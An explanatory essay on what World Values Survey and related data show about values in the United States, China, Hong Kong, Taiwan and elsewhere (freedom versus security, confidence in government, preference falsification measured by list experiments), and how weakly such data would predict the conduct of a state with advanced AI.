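# Public values in the United States, China and elsewhere, and what they predict about states with advanced AI

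## The question, and how values are compared across countries

Public values are what ordinary residents of a country care about, judging by what they say or choose. Since the 1960s, social scientists have compared them across borders by asking samples of people in each country the same questions, such as whether freedom matters more than security or how far one can trust a stranger. The largest academic project to do this, the World Values Survey (WVS), began in 1981 and has since surveyed people in more than 120 countries and territories. Psychologists and economists have added experiments in which people divide money between members of their own group and outsiders, or rate how much moral concern an animal deserves.

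Suppose one government gained a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) that its rivals could not close, and with it a lasting advantage in wealth and military power. These data bear on whether knowing its people's values would help predict how it would act. Going from a survey of citizens to a forecast about their state takes three steps, any of which can fail. People often skip these steps in online debates over whether American or Chinese leadership in AI would be better for the long-run future.

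### From survey answers to state conduct

Comparing values across countries depends first on whether people's answers reflect what they care about. People sometimes say they do things that they don't do. *World Values Survey* (2026), by the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis, found that 92% of Greeks say they always or usually vote, but official turnout in the national election of June 2023 was 53%. Answers distorted by fear are harder to detect. Universitas Sebelas Maret ran the latest Indonesian survey, and on its website one interviewer recalls respondents who gave "safe answers", while another recalls frequent refusals when the questions turned to politics. This worry is greater in China than in Indonesia, which holds competitive elections. Giving a public answer that differs from one's private opinion, usually from fear or a wish to please, is called preference falsification.

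Leaders then have to share the public's values or heed them. A ruler who never looks at a poll may still act on values he grew up with, and one who doesn't share the public's values may follow them to win an election or prevent a riot. If leaders neither share the public's values nor fear the public, those values don't predict what the state will do. The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, home of the American World Values Survey team, cites more than 4,000 publications as showing that ordinary people's values affect, among other things, how far democratic institutions emerge and flourish. But the political scientist Boris Sokolov points out in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (2021) that countries often remain undemocratic despite wide public support for democracy.

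Finally, whatever ties leaders to the public today must still hold in an AI-empowered state, one that uses advanced AI for much of its administration, economy, policing and military power. Governments now depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire and on workers whose taxes pay the soldiers. If machines did most of that work, leaders could ignore people they now have to placate. AI might also strengthen those ties by making it easier for a government to find out what its citizens want.

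Each step between survey scores and a state's behavior with advanced AI weakens the prediction. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that across many countries, survey scores correlate at 0.7 with people's real values, those values correlate at 0.7 with what governments do now, and what governments do now correlates at 0.7 with what they would do with advanced AI. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.) If nothing else connects survey scores to that future behavior, the correlations multiply: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.34. The scores would then account for roughly 12% of the variation in how states with advanced AI behave, even though most social scientists would call each of the three links strong. The current dispute is also about two particular countries, and a real tendency across a hundred countries might not hold between those two.

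### Which values matter, and by whose standard

If a lead in AI could last for generations, four kinds of value look especially important. One is concern for future people, because most of those who would live with the results have not been born and cannot vote or fight to protect their interests. Another is the breadth of the moral circle, the set of beings a person thinks deserve moral concern. This determines whether foreigners, farm animals and conceivably AI systems count at all. A powerful state with a narrow circle might serve its own citizens well and treat everyone else merely as a resource.

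Liberty matters to many people for its own sake. It also gives a society some chance of noticing its moral mistakes, because people can criticise, leave and experiment. Past societies have made enough of these mistakes that any permanent settlement reached today would probably contain a few. Collective welfare, the willingness to make personal sacrifices for a shared good, bears on whether a government would spread the gains from AI or let a small group keep them. It can conflict with liberty, because the shared good is the usual reason given for restricting people.

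None of this yields a ranking of countries, because judging which values are "good for the long run" requires an ethical view, which survey data can't supply. Suppose 70% of a country's people put security before freedom. (The figure is invented, but the WVS includes a similar question, and Chinese and American answers to it differ widely.) A liberal would see the result as a warning. Someone who thinks a state's first duty is to keep people alive would see it as good sense, and a utilitarian would want to know how the resulting policies affect well-being before judging it. Similarly, extending the moral circle to animals looks like progress only to someone who already thinks animals count.

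### The World Values Survey

*The World's Largest Social Science Infrastructure and Academic Survey Research Program* (Haerpfer and Kizilova, 2016) traces the WVS to a 1968 survey of France, with which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart tried to explain that year's student uprising. Inglehart found that many younger people, raised after the Second World War, ranked autonomy and personal freedom above economic security. A 1970 study of six European countries found the same. From 1973 the European Commission's regular opinion polls included Inglehart's questions, and the younger generation did not become more materialistic as it aged. This is decent early evidence for the first link, because it suggests that the generational difference was more than a passing mood.

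In 1981 a group of European researchers surveyed people's values in ten Western European countries. Other researchers repeated the study in ten more countries, including the United States, Japan, Hungary and South Africa, and these ten became the first wave of the World Values Survey (WVS), with 13,586 respondents. The sixth wave, from 2010 to 2014, had 86,274 respondents in 60 countries. A new wave begins about every five years, on the theory that values change too slowly for more frequent surveys to be useful.

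Each wave of the World Values Survey is a set of separate national surveys with a common questionnaire. Up to 65% of the questions carry over from one wave to the next, so researchers can follow trends. Wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022, required probability samples, in which every adult in the target population has a known chance of selection. Most countries had to reach an effective sample of 1,200 people, and large, varied ones such as China and the United States had to reach 1,500. The effective sample is the number of simple random interviews that would give the same precision. The Chinese data file, from 2018, has 3,036 cases, according to the survey catalogue IHSN. With an effective sample of 1,500, a percentage near 50 falls within about 2.5 points of the true figure 19 times out of 20, so random sampling error cannot explain a gap of 20 or 30 points between the two countries.

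The interview method might explain some of the difference between the two countries. In China, as in most countries, interviewers questioned respondents in person, while the American team used web questionnaires and telephone calls. People may admit things online that they would not tell a stranger face to face, so the difference could reflect the interview method as well as values, and the published percentages alone cannot separate the two.

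The World Values Survey Association, a non-profit, sets the survey's rules and checks its samples. National teams have to raise their own money, which leaves gaps in the data. Only 15 countries took part in at least five of the first six waves.

Wave 8 of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand and is scheduled to run until the end of 2026. In a call for researchers, the World Values Survey (2025) set a target of more than 80 countries. It listed the United States among those in or close to fieldwork and did not name China. A few national results are out, including those from Greece, where 1,200 people were interviewed in spring 2025. The British team, at the Policy Institute at King's College London, scheduled its survey for 2026. In June 2026 the World Values Survey's news page listed no international release of wave 8 data. Wave 7 therefore remains the basis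 for comparing China with the United States, and its Chinese interviews took place before the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT.

### Averages and the people behind them

News reports on these surveys usually compare averages or the share of people giving one answer, which leaves out a good deal. In the table, 100 people in each of three invented countries rate, from 1 to 5, how much weight their government should give to people living a century from now.

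| | 1 (none) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (a great deal) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3.00 |
| Country B | 5 | 15 | 35 | 30 | 15 | 3.35 |
| Country C | 2 | 18 | 60 | 18 | 2 | 3.00 |

People in Country B care more on average than people in Country A, but 85 of the 100 people in A have a counterpart in B who gave the same answer. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from A will give the higher rating about 28% of the time, and the two will tie another 25% of the time.

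In *A New Way to Look at the Data* (2019), the psychologists Paul Hanel, Gregory Maio and Antony Manstead compared people grouped by country, age, sex, income, education and religion on 22 variables. On average, the groups had 93% of their responses in common. Countries differed more than the other groupings did, according to a summary in Science Trends. In its worked example, British and Polish answers overlapped by about 86%. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) measures disagreement within countries by how far individuals stray from their country's average, and finds it rising in some countries and falling in others, with no general trend.

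Differences between countries can still do harm even when their answers largely overlap. If answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an overlap of 86% means that the averages lie about 0.35 standard deviations apart. (The formula is overlap = 2Φ(−d/2), where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point.) Nobody would notice such a gap in daily life, but the share of people more than three standard deviations above the lower average is about three times as large in the country with the higher average, at one in 250 against one in 740. Averages can also match while the extremes differ. A and C both score 3.00, but A has five times as many people who would give the future no weight at all.

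People at the extremes can matter more than those in the middle of the distribution. A cabinet or a politburo has a few dozen members at most, and they are not chosen at random. If ruthless people are more likely to rise to power, the number of them in a country may be a better guide to its leaders than the values of the average citizen. A small group that feels strongly can also win on an issue to which the majority is indifferent. And some harms take only a few people to carry out. A public that on average dislikes cruelty to prisoners may still include 2% who would enjoy it, which could be enough to supply a state's prison guards. Unfortunately, national surveys give the least information about these people. A sample of 1,500 will include only about two people of a type that makes up one in 740 of the population.

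### What can spoil a comparison

Who answers a survey can bias comparisons between countries. A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach, such as students or members of an online panel. Cross-cultural survey guidelines from the University of Michigan describe the risk of bias as "extreme" in samples where people's chances of being selected are unknown. Michael Muthukrishna, who measures cultural distance between societies, complains in Nautilus that psychologists who recruit online from around the world get participants who are only superficially diverse. A Chinese web panel and an American one may both consist largely of young, educated city dwellers, in which case comparing them misses most of the difference between the two countries. The comparison can also exaggerate the difference if the panels are unrepresentative in different ways.

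Translation effects arise when translating a question changes its meaning. WVS teams must translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks, and each version goes through several checks. Even a correct translation can shift the question. For example, the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", which English speakers can tell apart. People in different countries may also understand the same concept differently. According to work by Kirsch and Welzel that Sokolov describes, people in many autocracies who favour "democracy" have in mind a mixture of free elections and things like military or religious rule. This partly explains why democracy can be so popular in places that lack it.

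Response styles are habits of answering that have little to do with the question. Some people agree with whatever statement they are given, some choose the ends of a scale, and others keep to the middle. If such a habit is more common in one country, it shifts that country's average answer even when the underlying values are the same.

Measurement invariance means that a question or scale measures the same thing in each country. To test for it, researchers model each answer as a starting level, plus a slope times the person's underlying value, plus noise. The weakest form of invariance requires only that the same questions group together in every country. A stricter form also requires equal slopes, so that a unit means the same everywhere, as it does on two Celsius thermometers. Comparing averages requires equal starting levels as well, because a thermometer that reads two degrees too high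 would show a difference between two places with the same temperature.

Prominent WVS measures fail this test. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested a widely used index of twelve questions on personal autonomy, sexual and reproductive choice, gender equality and popular voice. The index did not meet even the weakest requirement across ten cultural zones. Only the part on sexual and reproductive choice, which covers divorce, abortion and homosexuality, passed across all WVS countries, and it did so under a more lenient version of the test.

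The index's designers think critics make too much of this. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the failure to scales with a fixed top and bottom. When nearly everyone in a country answers close to one end, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly, even if people understand the questions. They also argue that a measure can be trusted when it correlates with other facts about countries as theory predicts. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. A third group accepts in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* that a narrow use of the tests can mislead, but shows with simulations and WVS data that results can fit a theory and still be biased. Its WVS example is the choice index, the only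 part that had passed Sokolov's test.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument when the aim is to compare two countries' averages, because averaging over a country's people does not remove a bias they all share. The problem is worse for the choice between freedom and security, which is a single question. The standard test checks how answers to several questions are related, so it cannot be used on just one.

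## Freedom, security and equality in the World Values Survey

American and Chinese answers differ by 64 percentage points on two questions in wave 7 of the WVS. One is about confidence in the national government, and the other is a choice between freedom and security. For the second, respondents first hear or read that most people consider both important, then answer, "if you had to choose between them, which one would you consider more important?" According to *Trading off Liberty and Safety* (2021), a blog post analysing the data, 71% of Americans chose freedom in 2017, compared with 7% of Chinese respondents in 2018.

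### The samples and the size of the gap

The World Values Survey's American data file has 2,596 cases, according to the survey catalogue IHSN, and the Chinese file has 3,036. The Center for Public Opinion Research at Shanghai Jiao Tong University conducted the Chinese interviews from July to October 2018. The World Database of Happiness (2021) classes the Chinese sample as a multistage cluster sample of adults, which means that the team randomly selected areas and then people within them. Because neighbours tend to resemble each other, 3,036 such interviews provide less information than the same number with people chosen independently. But even if the effective sample were only 1,500, the margin of error on a figure of 7% would be about 1.3 points.

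Another tabulation, *Freedom or Security*, puts the American share at nearly 75%. The difference may come from weighting. The WVS files include weights that count members of under-represented groups more heavily so that the sample matches the adult population, and neither tabulation states whether it used them. Non-response probably doesn't explain the difference, since only 24 of the 2,596 Americans gave no answer to a companion question about freedom and equality. The choice of figure hardly affects the comparison with China.

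If we draw one American and one Chinese adult at random and use the lower American figure, the American will choose freedom and the Chinese adult security about 66% of the time (0.71 × 0.93). Both will choose security 27% of the time, both will choose freedom 5% of the time, and the American will choose security and the Chinese adult freedom 2% of the time. *Freedom or Security* gives a round 90% for security in China and 75% for freedom in the United States, which raises the 66% only to 67.5%.

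The American and Chinese samples have 36% of their responses on freedom and security in common, which is unusually low for a survey question. At least 29% of each sample choose security, and at least 7% choose freedom. Hanel, Maio and Manstead found that the groups they compared had 93% of their responses in common on average.

Still, a forced choice doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. Someone who thinks security is very slightly more important than freedom gives the same answer as someone who would give up elections to reduce petty crime. A near-unanimous result could therefore come from a country where everyone has only a slight preference, while a country divided between strongly held views could look moderate. The question also doesn't measure how much freedom a Chinese respondent would give up for a given reduction in crime, which would be more useful for predicting which policies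 the public would accept.

### Americans are unusual too

The contrast looks rather different when other countries are included. The figures for the Czech Republic and Slovakia come from CEDMO's *Freedom vs. security* (2024), those for Hong Kong from IHSN, and those for Indonesia and the European Union from *Freedom or Security*.

| | Survey year | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2017 | 71% | 29% |
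| European Union average | various | about 40% | about 60% |
| Czech Republic | 2022 | 35% | 63% |
| Slovakia | 2022 | 30% | 69% |
| Hong Kong | 2018 | 25% | 75% |
| Indonesia | 2018 | about 10% | about 90% |
| China | 2018 | 7% | 93% |

The average EU citizen is about as far from the American average as from the Chinese one, and Slovaks are much closer to the Chinese. *Freedom or Security* finds that the American share choosing freedom over security is by far the highest of any country in wave 7. People who cite the 71% and the 7% as evidence of a divide between democracies and autocracies are therefore relying on the most extreme democracy in the survey. Indonesia, also a democracy, is nearly level with China.

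Australia's answer may be the closest to the American one. *Trading off Liberty and Safety* puts the two countries within 0.2 standard deviations of each other on this question and on confidence in government. If those are standard deviations of individual answers, the gap on this question is at most about nine percentage points, so Australia would be at 62% or higher.

Yet a quarrel between Americans and Australians over lockdowns prompted the post's look at the data. In 2021 many Americans were alarmed at the restrictions that Australian state governments imposed against COVID-19. In a poll taken about a month into one lockdown, 58% of Australians wanted the restrictions to continue until a substantial proportion of children had been vaccinated. The two publics gave similar answers about freedom in the abstract but disagreed about a large, concrete loss of it. Vaccination rates and the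 course of the epidemic also differed between the two countries, but one would hope a values survey could help in a case like this, and this one would have been of little help.

The same post plots each country's preference for freedom against its income per head, and then against its level of democracy. Both relationships are weak, with an R² of around 0.1 (a correlation of about 0.3), which means that a straight-line relationship with either income or democracy accounts for only about 10% of the variation between countries. Knowing that a country is rich and democratic would slightly improve a guess at its people's answer, but the guess would still often be badly wrong.

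### Freedom against equality

A companion question replaces security with equality, and on it Americans look much less exceptional. The following shares are unweighted and include all cases in the data files, so they describe the people sampled and only approximate the populations. The Nigerian and Turkish figures are from the World Values Survey's *Freedom and Equality* (2024) pages, and the Dutch ones are from IHSN.

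| | Freedom | Equality | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.0% | 23.1% | 0.9% |
| Nigeria | 71.1% | 28.1% | 0.8% |
| Netherlands | 69.1% | 18.7% | 12.2% |
| Hong Kong | 61.6% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| Turkey | 41.2% | 56.1% | 2.7% |

Many Dutch respondents declined to choose, but 79% of those who did choose picked freedom, slightly more than the 77% of Americans. Nigerians, who are far poorer than the Dutch or Americans, answered much as Americans did.

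Hong Kong's answers show that people can prefer security to freedom without being indifferent to freedom. In the Hong Kong sample, 74.7% put security above freedom and 61.6% put freedom above equality, so at least 36% must have done both (74.7 + 61.6 − 100). This suggests that these respondents rank freedom second of the three and care about it a fair amount. The same could be true of many people in mainland China who chose security. If so, a government that restricted freedom to make incomes more equal might meet resistance from people who would accept the same restrictions to prevent disorder.

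### Collective welfare

WVS respondents also place themselves on a scale between making incomes more equal and giving larger rewards for individual effort, and on another between government and individual responsibility for people's welfare. Most people probably answer by comparing their ideal with what they already have. A Swede content with a large welfare state could therefore give the same middling answer as an American content with a small one. This makes average answers better evidence of the direction in which people want policy to move than of the kind of society they want, which limits their use in predicting whether a public would want the gains from AI spread widely.

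Questions that make everyone rank the same goals avoid some of this difficulty. The WVS has three such questions, each listing four goals, and respondents pick a first and a second choice. Some goals are "materialist", meaning they concern economic or physical security. Others, such as free speech or a less impersonal society, are "postmaterialist".

IHSN records that 55.6% of respondents in mainland China put a stable economy first on one of the three lists. In Hong Kong, where people were several times richer, the share was 55.9%. On the same list, 13.5% of mainland respondents and 19.8% of those in Hong Kong put a less impersonal and more humane society first. On another list, 40.5% of the Hong Kong sample put maintaining order first and only 17.9% put free speech first, though 42.6% had free speech among their top two.

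For their second choice from that list, Americans tended to pick a say in government decisions (28.9%) or free speech (27.0%), according to the World Values Survey's *Aims of respondent* page. In Hong Kong, the figures were 21.8% and 24.6%. Fighting rising prices was the second choice of 20.6% of Americans and 29.3% of Hong Kong respondents. Second choices are hard to compare, however, because someone who put free speech first cannot choose it again.

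Researchers combine the three lists into an index from 0, for people who prioritize only materialist goals, to 5, for those who prioritize every postmaterialist goal. In the 2018 Chinese sample of 3,036 people, 21.8% scored 0 and 0.2% (about six people) scored 5, according to IHSN.

This is weak evidence of collectivism. A person may want a stable economy for the country's sake or because they worry about their mortgage, and these motives would have very different consequences if a government could make the economy grow without most of its workers.

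### Confidence in government

The other 64-point gap is in confidence in the national government. *Trading off Liberty and Safety* reports that 95% of Chinese respondents had "a great deal" (49%) or "quite a lot" (46%) of confidence in it, compared with 31% of Americans (7% "a great deal"). Fear may have inflated the Chinese figure. Estimates of support tend to be lower in list experiments, in which people say how many statements they agree with but not which ones.

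Part of the difference seems to be regional. *China as Number One?* (Zhong and Inglehart, 2024), an edited book on Chinese values that draws on WVS data, compares confidence in the civil service across 111 countries. Confidence is above average in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau, Singapore and South Korea, and the median of the six is in the top fifth. South Korea and Taiwan are democracies, so one-party rule cannot be the whole explanation. The editors point to a long tradition in which talented people, including some from poor families, could rise to high office by passing examinations.

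Performance also affects confidence. Japan shares that tradition, but confidence in its civil service is below the middle of the table after decades of economic stagnation. This is a reason to doubt that the 95% would last through bad times. The Chinese interviews followed forty years of rapid growth and preceded the pandemic. Zhong and Inglehart describe how the lockdowns of 2022, which covered about a third of the population, led people to question the government's strategy. The American survey took place in the first year of Donald Trump's presidency.

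Confidence in government may also explain some of the answers about freedom and security. Two people who value freedom equally could still disagree about giving a government more power to keep order, because one expects officials to use that power well and the other sees it as dangerous. *Trading off Liberty and Safety* similarly suggests that societies misunderstand one another in a crisis because some people see government as a protector and want more of it, while others see it as a hindrance.

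If this is right, the 64-point gap in the choice between freedom and security reflects differences in both values and beliefs about the state. The distinction matters for forecasting because values acquired in childhood may last a lifetime, while a scandal or an economic slump can destroy confidence in a government within a few years. Chinese respondents who now prefer security might change their minds if they came to see the state as the main threat to their security.

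### What Hong Kong and Taiwan add

Comparing China with the United States can't separate the effect of culture from that of the political system, because the two countries differ in both. Hong Kong allows a partial test because most of its people share a language family, a written tradition and much family history with mainland China, but in 2018 they had independent courts and a critical press, though they could not elect their government. The Hong Kong team surveyed 2,075 adults between July and November that year, before the mass protests of 2019 and the national security law of 2020, so people had less reason to guard their answers than they would have later.

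In that sample, 25% chose freedom, 18 points more than on the mainland and 46 points fewer than in the United States. On a simple reading, institutions and wealth explain the first difference and culture explains the second, so culture matters more.

But the European figures undermine this reading. Hong Kong is only 5 points below Slovakia and 10 below the Czech Republic, neither of which has a Confucian tradition. If Chinese culture strongly reduced people's preference for freedom, these gaps would probably be larger. Hong Kong's 46-point gap with the United States may be due more to something distinctive about Americans.

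The 18-point gap between Hong Kong and the mainland is harder to explain. The mainland's censorship and schooling could account for it, as could its lower incomes and larger rural population. Some people in Hong Kong also come from families that left the mainland because they disliked its government, which would make the two populations differ even if institutions had no effect on values.

Taiwan, which has had free elections since the 1990s, offers evidence on whether people who rank security highly also want less democracy. *Democratic Values, Collective Security, and Privacy*, which used a survey of Taiwanese opinion from May 2020, during the pandemic, found that a vast majority put collective security above individual privacy, and that commitment to democratic values was stronger at the same time. These answers may not carry over to political surveillance, because in an epidemic one person's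 privacy can endanger another's life. They do show that a Chinese-speaking public can accept intrusive measures and still support democracy. Taiwanese people also feel fairly free in their own lives. In the 2019 WVS, 71% of the 1,223 Taiwanese respondents rated their freedom of choice and control at 7 or more out of 10.

The Pew Research Center found equally little sign of a trade-off in Hong Kong, where 82% of adults said that a democratic system in which two or more parties contest elections would be a good way to govern, compared with 84% in Taiwan. By specifying competing parties, Pew avoided some of the vagueness of the word "democracy". Pew did its fieldwork before new laws gave the Hong Kong government wider powers to punish people it considers a threat to national security. In a different survey, a large majority in Hong Kong put security before freedom, so many people there must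 hold that view and also favour multiparty elections.

### Inglehart's theory

Ronald Inglehart, who founded the WVS, argued that some publics rank security first because people there grew up unsure that they would survive. According to the survey's summary of his argument, relayed by Democracy Digest in *World Values Survey confirms democracy's long-term, but fragile appeal*, people everywhere want free choice and autonomy, but these are not the top priority for people who grew up with that uncertainty.

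The theory has two parts. The scarcity hypothesis is that people care most about whatever is in short supply, so the poor and the threatened want safety and income, while those who have enough of both turn to autonomy and self-expression. The socialisation hypothesis is that people form their basic values before adulthood and mostly keep them. Together they imply that a country's values change slowly after it becomes rich and safe, because most adults grew up before then and younger generations take time to replace them.

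China should be a good test of this, since few countries have become richer so quickly. A Chinese person aged 50 in 2018 was born during the Cultural Revolution and was about ten when Deng Xiaoping's market reforms began. If Inglehart is right, people of that age should put security first, and China's postmaterialism scores should be roughly as low as they are. The scores should also rise as people born in the 1990s and later make up more of the adult population. CEDMO offers the same explanation for Czechs and Slovaks, whose older generations grew up with Cold War tension and material shortages.

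Zhong and Inglehart don't treat this future as settled. Inglehart held that religious traditions and historical shocks also shape values, and the book's preface describes the theory as neither deterministic nor linear. According to the preface, the contributors disagree about China's present condition and its path, and Xi Jinping's government has more control over society and less interest in converging with Western values. John James Kennedy's chapter, "Contained Emancipative Social Values," describes waves of liberal and conservative change.

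The book's introduction places China on a map that Inglehart developed from WVS data. Factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions in answers to many questions, showed that two dimensions accounted for over half of the differences between the 43 countries surveyed around 1990. The first runs from traditional to secular values. China is at the secular end, with 3% of its people calling God very important in their lives, compared with 78% in the zone labelled African-Islamic. The second runs from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau have been close together on the map in successive waves, despite large differences in wealth and government. If prosperity alone determined values, Japan and China should have been much further apart in the 1990s.

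Within mainland China, the evidence gives the theory mixed support. *A Study on Environmental Concern in Mainland China* (Chai, 2025) used three waves of the WVS between 2005 and 2022. In each successive wave, more people wanted to protect the environment even at some cost in growth and jobs, which fits the theory, although few ever joined an environmental organisation. Age and education predicted environmental concern better than income or living in a city did. Chai takes this to favour the socialisation hypothesis over the scarcity hypothesis, but the results varied a good deal between waves and between the two questions. Chai also notes that environmental concern is an imperfect measure of postmaterialism, because worrying about breathing polluted air is a worry about physical survival.

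The Hong Kong survey challenges the scarcity hypothesis more directly. There, 81% of respondents called their neighbourhood very or quite secure, 87% said robberies there were infrequent or unheard of, and only 6% had been the victim of a crime in the past year. Yet three-quarters of respondents ranked security above freedom. Defenders of the theory can reply that older residents grew up poor or as refugees, and that many respondents may have taken "security" to mean a steady income. Comparing age groups would test the first reply.

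Spain is another awkward case. According to *The Security Versus Freedom Dilemma*, postmaterialism there has fallen below its 1990 and 2005 levels. Under the scarcity hypothesis, the long slump after the 2008 financial crisis might explain the fall, but values acquired in childhood should have lasted through it.

The weak correlations with income and democracy in *Trading off Liberty and Safety* are not a fair test of Inglehart's theory, because they use present income and the theory concerns conditions during each generation's youth. A fairer test is whether countries' values became more alike as poorer countries developed. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev found that national averages instead moved further apart over the survey's first four decades, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, as rich Western countries pulled away from the rest. Since many poorer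 countries grew quickly during those decades, security cannot be the only cause of the change. The delay built into the theory might partly explain this result, but the longer the delay, the less the theory helps forecast the next ten or twenty years.

### Could bad measurement explain the gap?

The map and the indexes combine many answers, and critics have challenged this most. Alemán and Woods argued in 2016 that Inglehart's two dimensions, and the related index of emancipative values, do not measure the same thing across most of the countries in the WVS. They found the measures more comparable among rich, established democracies. Sokolov later reached a similar conclusion about the emancipative index.

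Welzel and colleagues' defence, that such tests tend to fail where nearly everyone gives the same answer, is somewhat persuasive here. In the American sample, 71% chose freedom, so the variance of the answers is 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.21. In the Chinese sample, 7% did, so the variance is 0.07 × 0.93, or about 0.07, which is about a third as large. Chinese answers will therefore tend to correlate weakly with age, education or anything else, even if every respondent understood the question. A weak correlation within China is poor evidence that the question failed there, though it doesn't show that the question worked either.

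A simple model gives a sense of how large an error it would take to produce this result. Suppose that everyone leans to some degree toward freedom or security, that these leanings follow a bell curve of the same width in each country, and that people choose freedom when their leaning passes a certain point. If 71% of Americans and 7% of Chinese respondents choose freedom, the two countries' averages are about 2.0 standard deviations apart. If translation and habits of answering had pushed every Chinese answer half a standard deviation toward security, which would be a large bias, the true Chinese share choosing freedom would be 16%. If the error were about one standard deviation, China's true share would be level with Slovakia's.

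The Chinese word *anquan* has a broad meaning, which might make it more attractive than "security" is in English. But written Chinese uses the same word in Hong Kong, where the share choosing freedom was more than three times as high as on the mainland. Translation could therefore explain some of the gap between Hong Kong and the United States, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between Hong Kong and the mainland.

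The order of the questions could also affect the answers. In the full questionnaire, the choice between freedom and security follows 18 questions about crime, safety, and worries such as war and unemployment, which might make people more cautious. IHSN's listing of the Chinese data file includes only seven of the 18. If these questions made people more likely to choose security, the effect should have been stronger in Hong Kong, where the team asked all of them.

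Interview methods also differed beyond China and the United States, which makes the results harder to compare. The World Values Survey reports that Australians answered online or by post, and that Hong Kong's team used both paper interviews and web forms. A face-to-face interview might add several points to the Chinese share for security, especially if respondents thought "freedom" was the politically risky answer, but it would have to add more than 60 to explain the whole difference from the United States. Caution in front of an interviewer could much more easily explain the 18-point difference between the mainland and Hong Kong.

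## Whether people in China answer political questions truthfully

In wave 7 of the WVS, about 95% of Chinese respondents expressed confidence in their national government and 93% chose security over freedom. People who were afraid of the government would probably give an interviewer the same answers. The economist Timur Kuran argued that communist governments in Eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell because many citizens opposed them in private but supported them in public, so nobody knew how large the opposition was. He called this behavior preference falsification. If many Chinese respondents also hide their views, part of the gap between Chinese and American answers reflects fear.

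### Signs of caution

Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, reports never having heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer. But respondents can't be sure they won't, because they usually don't know who is asking or whether the government will see their answers.

Some cautious people refuse to answer. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) measured how much more often people answered "don't know" or gave no answer to three WVS questions about government, democracy and human rights than to three harmless questions, such as whether most people can be trusted. The comparison is meant to exclude people who skip questions because they have no opinion. The gap averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies, so people in most authoritarian countries were hardly more reluctant to answer. But the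 gaps in the Chinese samples from 2001, 2007 and 2012 were among the largest. Older people, women and the less educated were the most likely to hold back. Among Chinese people born in the late 1980s and early 1990s, refusals were about as rare as in Western democracies.

Other evidence on fear is mixed. Shen and Truex cite an experiment in which learning that the survey had links to the Communist Party did not make Chinese respondents' answers more politically correct. They also cite work by Jiang and Yang, who found that answers to sensitive questions diverged from answers to harmless ones after the 2006 purge of Shanghai's party secretary. This suggests that people had become more careful.

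### How a list experiment works

None of this shows how many people answer falsely. List experiments try to measure that by letting people express a risky opinion without stating it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees a few harmless statements, and each person reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. The treatment group does the same with one sensitive statement added, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Because the assignment is random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often on average, so any difference between their average counts should come from the sensitive statement.

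Suppose the control group's average is 2.10 and the treatment group's is 2.75. Each person who agrees with the sensitive statement adds one to their count, so the difference of 0.65 means 65% agree with it. If 90% say they agree when asked directly, the estimated preference falsification is 25 percentage points.

The added privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 1 in their counts, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063. The margin of error is about twice that, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 53% to 77%. Asking all 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 3 points, and a list experiment would need about 17,000 people to match it.

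Privacy also fails when someone agrees with none or all of the statements. Someone who rejects every harmless statement and opposes Xi has to report zero, which reveals their opinion. Researchers therefore choose harmless items so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them. Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, asked people how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. At most 5.5% of the control group answered zero or four.

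### Estimates from China

The political scientist Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in the Chinese WVS of 2012–13, in which interviewers questioned a national sample face to face. According to Nicholson and Huang, 92% of respondents said directly that they trusted the central government, and the list estimate was 88%. On this evidence, few respondents claimed to trust the government out of fear. But some of the harmless statements on Tang's list were about things an official could check, such as attending a sports match every week, which may have made respondents feel less anonymous.

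Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found a far larger gap in a 2024 article that Truex discusses. They ran online surveys of about 2,000 people each in June and November 2020, using quotas to make the samples resemble the 2010 census in age, sex, income and province. In June, 94% said directly that they supported Xi, compared with a list estimate of 65–70%. The direct and list figures were 91% and about 65% for the statement that the government worked for the people, and 86% and just over 50% for the statement that China's system of government was the best they could think of. November's results were similar. The article gives the average gap as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another.

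Carter, Carter and Schick also asked about protest. When asked directly in June, 64% said they would not join a protest against the government, and only 8% of these (about 5% of the whole sample) gave fear as their reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40% agreed that they would stay away because they were afraid. The difference may not all be hidden fear, because the direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, while someone who felt both could agree with the statement in the list.

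The three researchers regard their list figures as an upper bound on real support. People in China know that the state monitors the internet, so some may have hidden their opposition even when they only had to report a number. Estimated support was also highest for the statement that named Xi and lowest for the vaguer one about the system, which could mean that people were still being careful or that they like Xi more than the system. The figures are an upper bound only if the list format doesn't push estimates down.

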